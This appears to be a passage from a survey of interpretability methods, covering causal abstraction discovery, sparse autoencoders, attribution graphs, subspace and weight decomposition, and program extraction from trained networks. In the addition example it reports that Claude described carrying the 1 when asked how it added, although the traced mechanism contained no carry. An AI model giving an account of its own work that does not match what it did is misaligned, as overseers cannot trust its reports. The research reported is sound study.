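Saulus and colleagues argue that anchors are plausible in a large neural network, because a few neurons may serve a single concept even if most serve many. They also point out that constructive abstraction is stricter, since it requires every neuron to belong to one variable. But the anchor assumption fails in the earlier two-neuron network with rotated inputs, where factors for the two inputs would have no in-anchors. Rotating the activations first would solve this, but DAS needs a hypothesis to find the right rotation.

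Even when the wiring is unique, a factor's values can be relabelled in any one-to-one way. For example, a factor for whether a number is even could be 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, or the reverse. The rule that maps the factor to the neurons it feeds would change, but the neurons' activations would stay the same.

The factors are more tightly constrained if each is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it. Suppose a factor has an out-anchor, a neuron that depends on that factor alone. If two models with the same wiring always predict the same activation for this neuron, their versions of the factor must weight the incoming neurons in the same proportions. The two versions can then differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The same is true if the neurons depend linearly on the factors.

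### How the factors are learned

The method that Saulus and colleagues built on these results is called unsupervised causal abstraction discovery, or UCAD. It learns the factors by predicting each neuron's activation from earlier neurons, with all the information passing through the factors. Each neuron can feed a given factor, receive from it or have no link to it. Training adjusts the probabilities of these options, $\Phi$, and the rules, $\Theta$, to maximise

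$$S(\Phi, \Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{G',\, i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{X \notin I} \log p_\Theta\big(x_X \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)}\big)$$

Here $G'$ is a graph drawn from the current probabilities, $i$ is an intervention (or none), $I$ is the set of neurons whose values the intervention fixes, and $\mathbf{x}$ is a set of recorded activations. For every neuron $X$ not in $I$, the score adds the log probability that the model assigns to its activation, given $\mathrm{Pa}(X)$, the neurons that influence it. UCAD assumes Gaussian noise, so training mostly consists of reducing squared errors.

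The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

- The graph has no loops. In a layered network, all the neurons that feed a factor must come from earlier layers than the neurons it feeds.
- Every factor has at least one in-anchor and one out-anchor.
- The number of links stays below a limit, which was 20% of the possible links in the experiments.

Better predictions also tighten a bound on the average mismatch between the network and the learned high-level model, as long as there is a limit on how much the learned rules amplify small differences.

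### Tests on simulated systems

Saulus and colleagues first generated random factor graphs with anchors, using 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, and gave UCAD the correct number of factors. For each of five graphs per setting, they trained dozens of models. Among the models that satisfied the constraints, they kept the one that best predicted held-out data.

To score the result, they paired each learned factor with a true one so that the correlations, ignoring their signs, were as high as possible. In the 13 settings where the theory allows a perfect score of 1, the average was 0.83. This needs a baseline, because a set of badly mixed factors can still correlate well with the true ones when there are only a few to match. They therefore applied random rotations to either the true factors or the learned ones, which mixes them deliberately. The table gives the mean correlations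 in six settings:

| Simulated system | Variables, factors | Learned factors | True factors rotated | Learned factors rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, no noise | 16, 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Layered, no noise | 64, 6 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Not layered, no noise | 16, 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Not layered, no noise | 64, 6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Not layered, noise | 16, 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
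| Not layered, noise | 64, 6 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The learned factors score 0.81 on average, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 after the rotations. UCAD tends to separate the factors, but the improvement over a random mixture is smaller than one would expect from the headline figure, and results varied a lot between graphs.

In two of the linear settings, both with 16 variables, a linear combination of the learned factors reproduced the true factors perfectly, yet the one-to-one correlations averaged only 0.88 and 0.87. UCAD had captured all the information but left the factors partly mixed, which the anchors were supposed to prevent. When the rules were non-linear both into and out of the factors, the correlation fell to 0.63. Some of this drop is expected, because the theory then allows any one-to-one relabelling. A score that also detects non-linear relationships was 0.70 with 16 variables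 and 0.79 with 64.

Interventional data made little difference in the one setting that tested its value, a linear system with 64 variables. UCAD scored 0.83 without it and 0.81 with it. All these scores measure how well UCAD recovered the factors' values. Saulus and colleagues do not report how often UCAD found the correct arrows between factors, so there is less evidence that it can recover the high-level graph.

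### Divisibility by 6

In the only test on neural networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five small networks to recognise multiples of 6 among the whole numbers below one million. This task has a familiar solution, since a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. Divisibility by 2 depends on the last digit, and divisibility by 3 depends on the sum of the digits. The networks received the six digits separately, had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and were almost always right.

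For each network, Saulus and colleagues recorded all 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 ordinary inputs. They also overwrote each neuron in turn on 500 inputs, using values it had taken on other inputs, and recorded the results. UCAD then learned three factors from these data. To find out what the factors represented, they compared them with four concepts that the networks might plausibly use and three that should be irrelevant. The table shows each concept's best score with any factor, averaged over the five networks. The dependence score also detects non-linear relationships.

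| Concept | Correlation | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Saulus and colleagues report an average dependence score of 0.72 for the plausible concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the separate scores, since the average of even the three highest is only 0.58.

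The strongest result is for divisibility by 2, which is also the easiest concept to compute because it depends on a single digit. This result may also account for most of the correlation with divisibility by 6, since every multiple of 6 is even and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.45. A factor that tracked only whether the number was even, with a correlation of 0.80, would have a correlation of about 0.36 with divisibility by 6, close to the observed 0.37. However, the same overlap would explain only about 0.39 of the dependence score of 0.55, so the factor may also capture something beyond evenness.

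Divisibility by 3 is the harder half of the task because it depends on all the digits. Its dependence score was clearly higher than that of divisibility by 5, an irrelevant control, but its correlation was no higher. The correlation may be no higher because the networks finish computing divisibility by 3 in the last hidden layer. No factor could then hold the result, since every factor must feed neurons in a later layer and can therefore get its value only from the first two hidden layers.

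The networks may also test for divisibility by 3 in an unusual way. Saulus and colleagues suggest a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. A low score could therefore mean either that UCAD failed or that it found something unexpected, and a comparison with human concepts cannot distinguish the two. UCAD can score well only by finding concepts that someone had already thought of, and a researcher could have tested those with DAS.

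An intervention would be a better test because it does not require the factors to have names. A researcher could change a factor in the network and check whether the learned model predicts the effect. Anchors suggest a way to do this. In the seven-neuron example, changing $X_1$ affects $Z_1$ but not $Z_2$, while changing $X_2$ affects both. Saulus and colleagues leave experiments on steering networks to future work. Their learned models also cover only the hidden neurons, so predicting the network's answer would take another step.

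### The wiring is already known

UCAD comes from a field in which the connections between variables are usually unknown. For example, a biologist who measures thousands of genes does not know which ones influence which others. A neural network's code, by contrast, specifies every connection. In the divisibility networks, each neuron feeds all 32 neurons in the next layer.

Two factors are enough to reproduce the wiring of these networks. One takes input from all of the first layer and feeds all of the second, and the other takes input from all of the second and feeds all of the third. Every neuron is an anchor, so by the uniqueness theorem this is the only anchored factorisation. The high-level model therefore has one factor influencing another. Each factor would have to carry whatever its layer passes on, so the model would be a correct abstraction but would explain almost nothing about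 divisibility.

The three factors that UCAD learned cannot match this wiring, because any wiring with three anchored factors has a Boolean rank of three. The 20% limit on links also excludes it, because the two-factor solution needs two-thirds of the possible links. With three factors and 96 neurons, 20% is about 57 links, so at least 39 neurons would have no link to any factor.

The learned graph therefore shows, at best, the network's strongest influences. It could still be useful, but it leaves out weaker connections, and the proofs of consistency and uniqueness apply only to networks whose influences pass through the factors. Ignoring the weaker connections could also create the cholesterol problem, where a factor has the same value for two activation patterns with different effects.

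These networks also don't fit the statistical assumptions behind the proof that the wiring can be learned from data. One assumption is that the recorded variables have no unrecorded common causes, but the neurons in the first hidden layer all depend on the digits, which are not among the 96 recorded variables.

Another assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables are statistically independent only when the graph implies that they are. This often fails in systems without randomness. Suppose neuron $a$ completely determines neuron $b$, which completely determines neuron $c$. Once we know $a$, we also know $b$, so observing $b$ adds no information about $c$. A standard test would suggest that $b$ has no direct effect on $c$, even though it is the only neuron that directly affects $c$.

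Overwriting $b$ would reveal the effect, and UCAD's training data include such interventions. UCAD also did about as well on simulated systems without noise (average correlation 0.84) as on those with noise (0.81). The lack of randomness may therefore matter little in practice, but the proof does not guarantee a correct answer for these networks.

The theory also requires the correct number of factors. For the divisibility task, Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors and kept the models that predicted new data best. They could make a natural guess because they knew how a person would solve the problem. They would have no such guide for protein folding, and they have not yet studied what UCAD learns when the number is wrong.

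Since the connections are already known, a method designed for neural networks could skip the search for them and instead look for the few combinations of activations that carry most of the influence from one layer to the next. It could then work out how those combinations affect each other.

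## Finding features and subspaces before the causal model

Many researchers already work in roughly this order, splitting the network into parts without specifying what any part should mean and only then looking for an algorithm. The usual reason, given in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), is that methods like DAS "demand that researchers begin with the answer", which makes them a poor way to find mechanisms that nobody expects.

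Researchers disagree about what to split. Most work splits activations into single directions, but some methods look for whole subspaces or split the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

Single neurons are an obvious choice of part, but most of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

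$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is on this input. $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training favours a small error and few active features. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 features per dimension of the activations in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. To work out what a feature represents, a person (or one of the agents described earlier) looks at the texts that activate it.

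A list of features isn't a causal model, so the next step is to find out which features affect the answer and how they affect each other. Suppose the model has read "The teacher" and must choose between "is" and "are". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in $m$ when the feature alone takes the value it has on "The teachers". There are far too many features to swap one at a time, but a gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

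$$\text{effect of } a \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}})$$

In practice, Marks and colleagues added up gradients at ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They kept the features with large effects, then estimated the links between those features in a similar way to produce a sparse feature circuit.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. But some of the nodes are SAE errors, and one error node can hold far more information than one neuron.

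A harder case is "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The circuit for sentences like this contains features that detect the number of the main subject, others that detect clause boundaries, and others that promote singular or plural verbs. Together these are close to an algorithm, but Marks and colleagues had cut the circuit to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable, and at that size it reproduced only 21% of the model's performance.

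### One graph, from features to a story

Researchers at Anthropic extended this approach to a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. In this version, each feature depends on the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. With the largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of varied prompts.

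To study a single prompt, they add error terms that make the two models' outputs agree exactly. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph shows all these contributions.

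Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. One of the graphs is for the sum 36 + 59, and people made many of the decisions behind it:

| Step | In the addition graph | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a prompt | "calc: 36+59=" | People |
| Compute the graph | Active features and their links | Algorithm |
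| Prune it | Typically removes 90% of nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour | Algorithm, with thresholds people chose |
| Label features | One is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 | People, using plots of 10,000 sums |
| Group features into "supernodes" | Several features become "the sum is near 92" | People |
| Draw the simplified diagram | A few groups and the main arrows | People |
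| Test it | Reverse a group's activity and see what changes | People choose the groups, and the network produces the result |

The finished diagram has two main routes to the answer. In the first, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The second adds approximate values, with something near 36 plus something near 60 giving a sum near 92. Together they give 95. The diagram contains no carry, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including "carried the 1".

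Addition features are unusually easy to label because the plots show exactly which sums activate them. But when Ameisen and colleagues had only examples of ordinary text, they mislabeled the "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". Labels for vaguer concepts are presumably less reliable.

The tests mostly agreed with the diagram, which correctly predicted which route would be disrupted but did not reliably predict the new last digit. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough-size route largely intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added last digits of 9 and 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

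Swapping features gave clearer results. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas", activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and got "Sacramento". They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in academic references, where Claude predicted the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing that feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998.

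Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to both group and label features. That pipeline does not use each feature's layer and token, or the influence of features on each other, even though a causal graph should represent that influence. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit.

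### Whether the features are the right parts

People have to group features partly because many are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become narrower as the dictionary grew, a problem known as feature splitting.

A more basic worry is that the features an SAE finds may depend on its random starting weights. If the features are natural parts of the network, SAEs that start from different weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across runs.

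Later results are more encouraging, though they vary a lot. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

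| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active. Raising that number improves reconstruction of the activations but makes the features less stable. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

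Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper decline in Pythia-70M. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, most features were rarely or never active, and only 16% of the rest were stable. Their standard was easier to meet, since a feature had to reappear in just two other runs. Both studies kept the training data in the same order for every run, which probably makes features easier to match.

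Researchers may not need many runs to find the stable features. Using six measurements from a single run, Lim and colleagues ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to be stable, the opposite of what they had expected.

Instability matters less if the unstable features have little effect on the model's predictions, and they seem to have little. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of stable features also scored better. But high description scores are weak evidence by themselves, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get them, even though few of their features were stable.

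The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs broadly recovered the shared subspace but split it into different features each time. In such cases, the subspace may be a better unit of analysis than the individual feature.

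### Finding subspaces from the data alone

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which looks for subspaces directly. NDM relies on the fact that a variable can have only one value at a time. For example, if the previous word is "the", it can't also be "a". Huang and Hahn argue that a network can pack the features for a variable's values into one subspace with little confusion, while features that often occur together need separate subspaces.

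NDM rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$, as DAS does, and cuts the new coordinates into $S$ groups. It then chooses the rotation that brings each recording as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each group:

$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big) \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of recording $n$ that falls in subspace $s$ after the rotation, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there.

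The two-neuron network from earlier, whose neurons hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ rotated by 20 degrees, shows why this can work. If we record it once on each of its four inputs, the first neuron takes the values −0.34, 0, 0.60 and 0.94, so each recording is 0.34 away from its nearest neighbour. The distance is also 0.34 for the second neuron, for a total of 0.68. Rotating back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are always 0 or 1. Every recording then has an exact match in each coordinate, so the total is 0. DAS could find this rotation only after someone had specified what swapping $x_1$ should do, whereas NDM can find it without that information but returns the two coordinates unnamed.

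NDM also has to determine the size of each subspace. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one tells you about another. If the mutual information between two subspaces is too high for their size, NDM merges them and continues training.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 small, using two circuits that other researchers had worked out. One picks the right name in the earlier sentence about Mary and John, and the other completes a range of years with a later year. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, swapped one subspace at a time, and measured how much each swap affected the answer. They summarised the results with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. They considered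 anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

The main competitor was a set of subspaces built from clusters of SAE features:

| Information changed | NDM | SAE clusters | NDM, per dimension | SAE clusters, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
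| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Huang and Hahn report an overall average of 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for the SAE clusters and 0.21 for a random rotation. These averages include a third version of the score, which adjusts for how much the activations vary in each subspace. Without any adjustment, NDM and the SAE clusters are almost level, at 0.69 and 0.68, so NDM's advantage depends on the adjustments. Adjusting makes sense because a large subspace can have a large effect merely because it contains more of the activation vector. Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose NDM's settings, which probably raises its scores somewhat.

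They then tried two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace affected only the recalled answer, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the copied answer. Nobody knows the full circuits behind these answers, so the result is suggestive but can't show that the subspaces are correct.

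The smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions, which may be far too many for a variable with only a few values, such as whether a review is positive. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. NDM also assumes that the variables lie at right angles, which may not be true. Because the objective uses only the recorded activations and not the later layers, it could pick out information the network stores but doesn't use.

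### Splitting the weights

The weights, unlike the activations, are what carries out the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

A layer's weight matrix can be written as a sum of pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output. There are infinitely many ways to do this. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) looks for one in which the network needs only a few pieces for any given token.

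A second network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The language model's output should hardly change, whichever numbers VPD chooses. VPD can't try every combination, so it tries some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for ones that change the output a lot.

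The requirement covers every combination because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the score for "yes" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test would classify both as unimportant. Removing only one would change the answer, so VPD has to count both as important.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used an earlier version of this idea to recover a known two-step circuit in a toy transformer and to find pieces for concepts such as "golf" in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues have since split all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and processing a typical token required 205 of them.

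Many of these pieces have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it". Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time, and one head in this model attends mainly to the previous token. VPD found a pair of pieces that produces this behaviour in several heads at once. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for closing brackets and choosing gendered pronouns, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

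VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used nearly all the extra features.

The decomposition is still only approximate. Keeping just the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12% of its training. The divergence from the original output also rose from 0.83 to 25 when the search for harmful combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but removing pieces rated unimportant by VPD can still change the model's output substantially.

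### From parts to a causal model

Even a perfect set of features would still have to be organised into the variables and rules of a high-level model. For the question about Dallas, that model would have a variable for the state, with fifty possible values, and a rule that gives each state's capital. The attribution graphs contain features for Texas on one prompt and California on another, and Lindsey and colleagues had to recognise that these could be two values of the same variable. Features are active to different degrees, often several at a time, and training an SAE or transcoder doesn't show which ones exclude each other.

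NDM comes closer to a causal model, because each subspace is a candidate for a whole variable. Someone still has to decide which activations count as the same value, and the method doesn't provide rules that connect one subspace to another. Huang and Hahn suggest working out these rules from the weights but leave that to future work.

Attribution graphs do show how features are connected, but only for one prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 contains the features that are active on that sum, so it doesn't show what would happen with 38 + 59. It is better at predicting the effects of interventions on the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect on the second feature of disabling the first. However, the replacement model increasingly diverged from the original in the layers after an intervention.

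They also calculated connections that don't depend on the prompt. For addition, most of these made sense once they had excluded features that are rarely active on sums. Across all text, many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice.

Because the graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, they can also fail to show how the model chose an answer. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this to a feature active on the text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further by hand to find features that seem to mark correct answers. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

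Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, and defenders of this approach don't usually claim that it is a finished explanation. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend viewing SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, the poor results of SAE features on the MIB benchmark are less damaging than they seem, because MIB only includes variables that somebody had already thought of.

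The best argument for this approach is that its results have surprised the researchers using it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude wrote rhyming poems, features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were often active before the line had begun. In a sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, and a researcher testing that hypothesis would have had no reason to run DAS at the start.

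In a more practical example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the circuit and removed features that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%, although nobody had specified in advance that gender was the problem.

A mechanism found this way can also be tested as a hypothesis with the kind of swap that DAS uses. For example, a swap could copy only the last digit of the answer, 9, from the source 18 + 11 into the base 27 + 64. If Claude uses schoolbook addition, the tens digit stays 9, so the result should be 99. If it instead picks a number near 91 that ends in the copied digit, it should answer 89.

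## Extracting programs from trained networks

Some researchers try to automate the step from a network's parts to variables and rules by extracting a program from the network. A working program must specify every variable and rule, so it is about as complete as a high-level model can be. The investigator chooses a task and a programming language but doesn't have to propose an algorithm.

### From hidden states to Python

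Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. At step $i$, such a network combines a new item, $x_i$, with its hidden state, the list of numbers that serves as its running summary, and then computes an output:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

If the hidden state only ever takes a limited number of distinct values, the network is a finite state machine. A table can then describe it completely, by listing the next state for each combination of state and input. MIPS looks for this table and then for short formulas that reproduce it:

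1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that solves the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that computes the same thing.
3. Record the hidden states and convert them into whole numbers or bits.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce $f$ and $g$.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

MIPS uses an integer autoencoder to convert hidden states to whole numbers. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS keeps only $k$. For hidden states made of several numbers, it similarly looks for a regular grid. When the states instead form two, four or eight clusters, MIPS can treat each cluster as a combination of bits.

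One of the tasks was binary addition. The network receives two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, starting with the ones digits. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, which fell into four tight clusters. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, and MIPS chose the labelling that gave the shortest program. With clearer variable names, the program is:

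```
def add(s, t):
    carry, answer = 0, []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = (carry + s[i] + t[i]) > 1
        answer.append(digit)
    return answer
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. Here is the program adding 3 (binary 0011) and 6 (binary 0110):

| Step | Digits read | Carry before | New digit | New carry |
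|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the new digits from bottom to top gives 1001, which is 9. The last two columns are the two bits that label the clusters, so steps 2 and 3 leave the network in the same cluster. Nobody had told MIPS to look for a carry, which is exactly what a researcher using DAS would have had to specify. (MIPS called the variable `b`, and a person recognised it.)

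MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that its program for each of them always gave the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 30 and failed on 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. But GPT-4 Turbo saw only a pair of ten-number lists for each task and never saw the network, so its score measures how well it guesses rules from examples.

Two problems caused most of the failures. In some tasks, the hidden states were too noisy, and a few wrong entries in a table can make a search for an exact formula fail. In others, such as finding which of two digits has appeared more often, the network stored a continuous quantity, so there was no finite table to find.

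Even a correct program can be awkward to read. The program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

### A programming language for transformers

Transformers have no single hidden state that passes from step to step, so a state machine is a poor template for them. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which earlier positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" collects information from them, so together they describe an attention head. Element-wise operations change the information at each position separately, as an MLP does.

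Suppose a network has to copy the list 14, 23, 6, 9, and has written 14 and 23 so far. A RASP program can find the next number in two steps. First, every position selects the position before it and stores its token, so the position of the 6 stores "23". Then the current position, which holds 23, selects the position that stored "23" and copies its token, which is 6. This works as long as no number appears twice.

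Researchers first used RASP to compile programs into transformers, the reverse of extracting them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled transformers use only hard attention, which selects positions instead of weighting them, and often have more layers than they need. Researchers therefore learn little about what ordinary training produces by recovering programs from compiled transformers. *Learning Transformer Programs* describes a modified transformer that can be trained and then converted into a program, but this method doesn't explain ordinary transformers either.

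In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate normally trained transformers with the standard GPT-2 design into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses weighted attention as real transformers do.

The translation begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. In the first layer, a position's activation vector is $Et + Pp$, where $t$ and $p$ are lists with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then a sum of four terms:

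$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + \dots$$

$Q$ and $K$ are the attention head's own weights. The matrix in the term shown has one row and one column for each vocabulary token, so a person can look up how strongly 23 attends to 6. The other three terms compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Each becomes a separate "select" line in the program.

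Later layers work the same way, with a new variable for every path that information can take through the network. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly what the network does if a fixed scale could replace the changing one used in layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is a step in transformers that rescales each activation vector according to how spread out its values are.

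An exact translation can be useless in practice. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a network with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore simplify it:

1. They replace layer normalisation with fixed scales.
2. They learn which connections the network can do without, and replace the information that those connections carried with constants. This happens in stages, so they never have to write out the full program.
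3. They try to split each MLP into separate functions with one input each.
4. They replace functions and matrices with ready-made ones from a library where possible. The library includes "same token", "previous position" and "keep only the largest value".
5. They push the numbers in the remaining matrices towards zero or other whole numbers.

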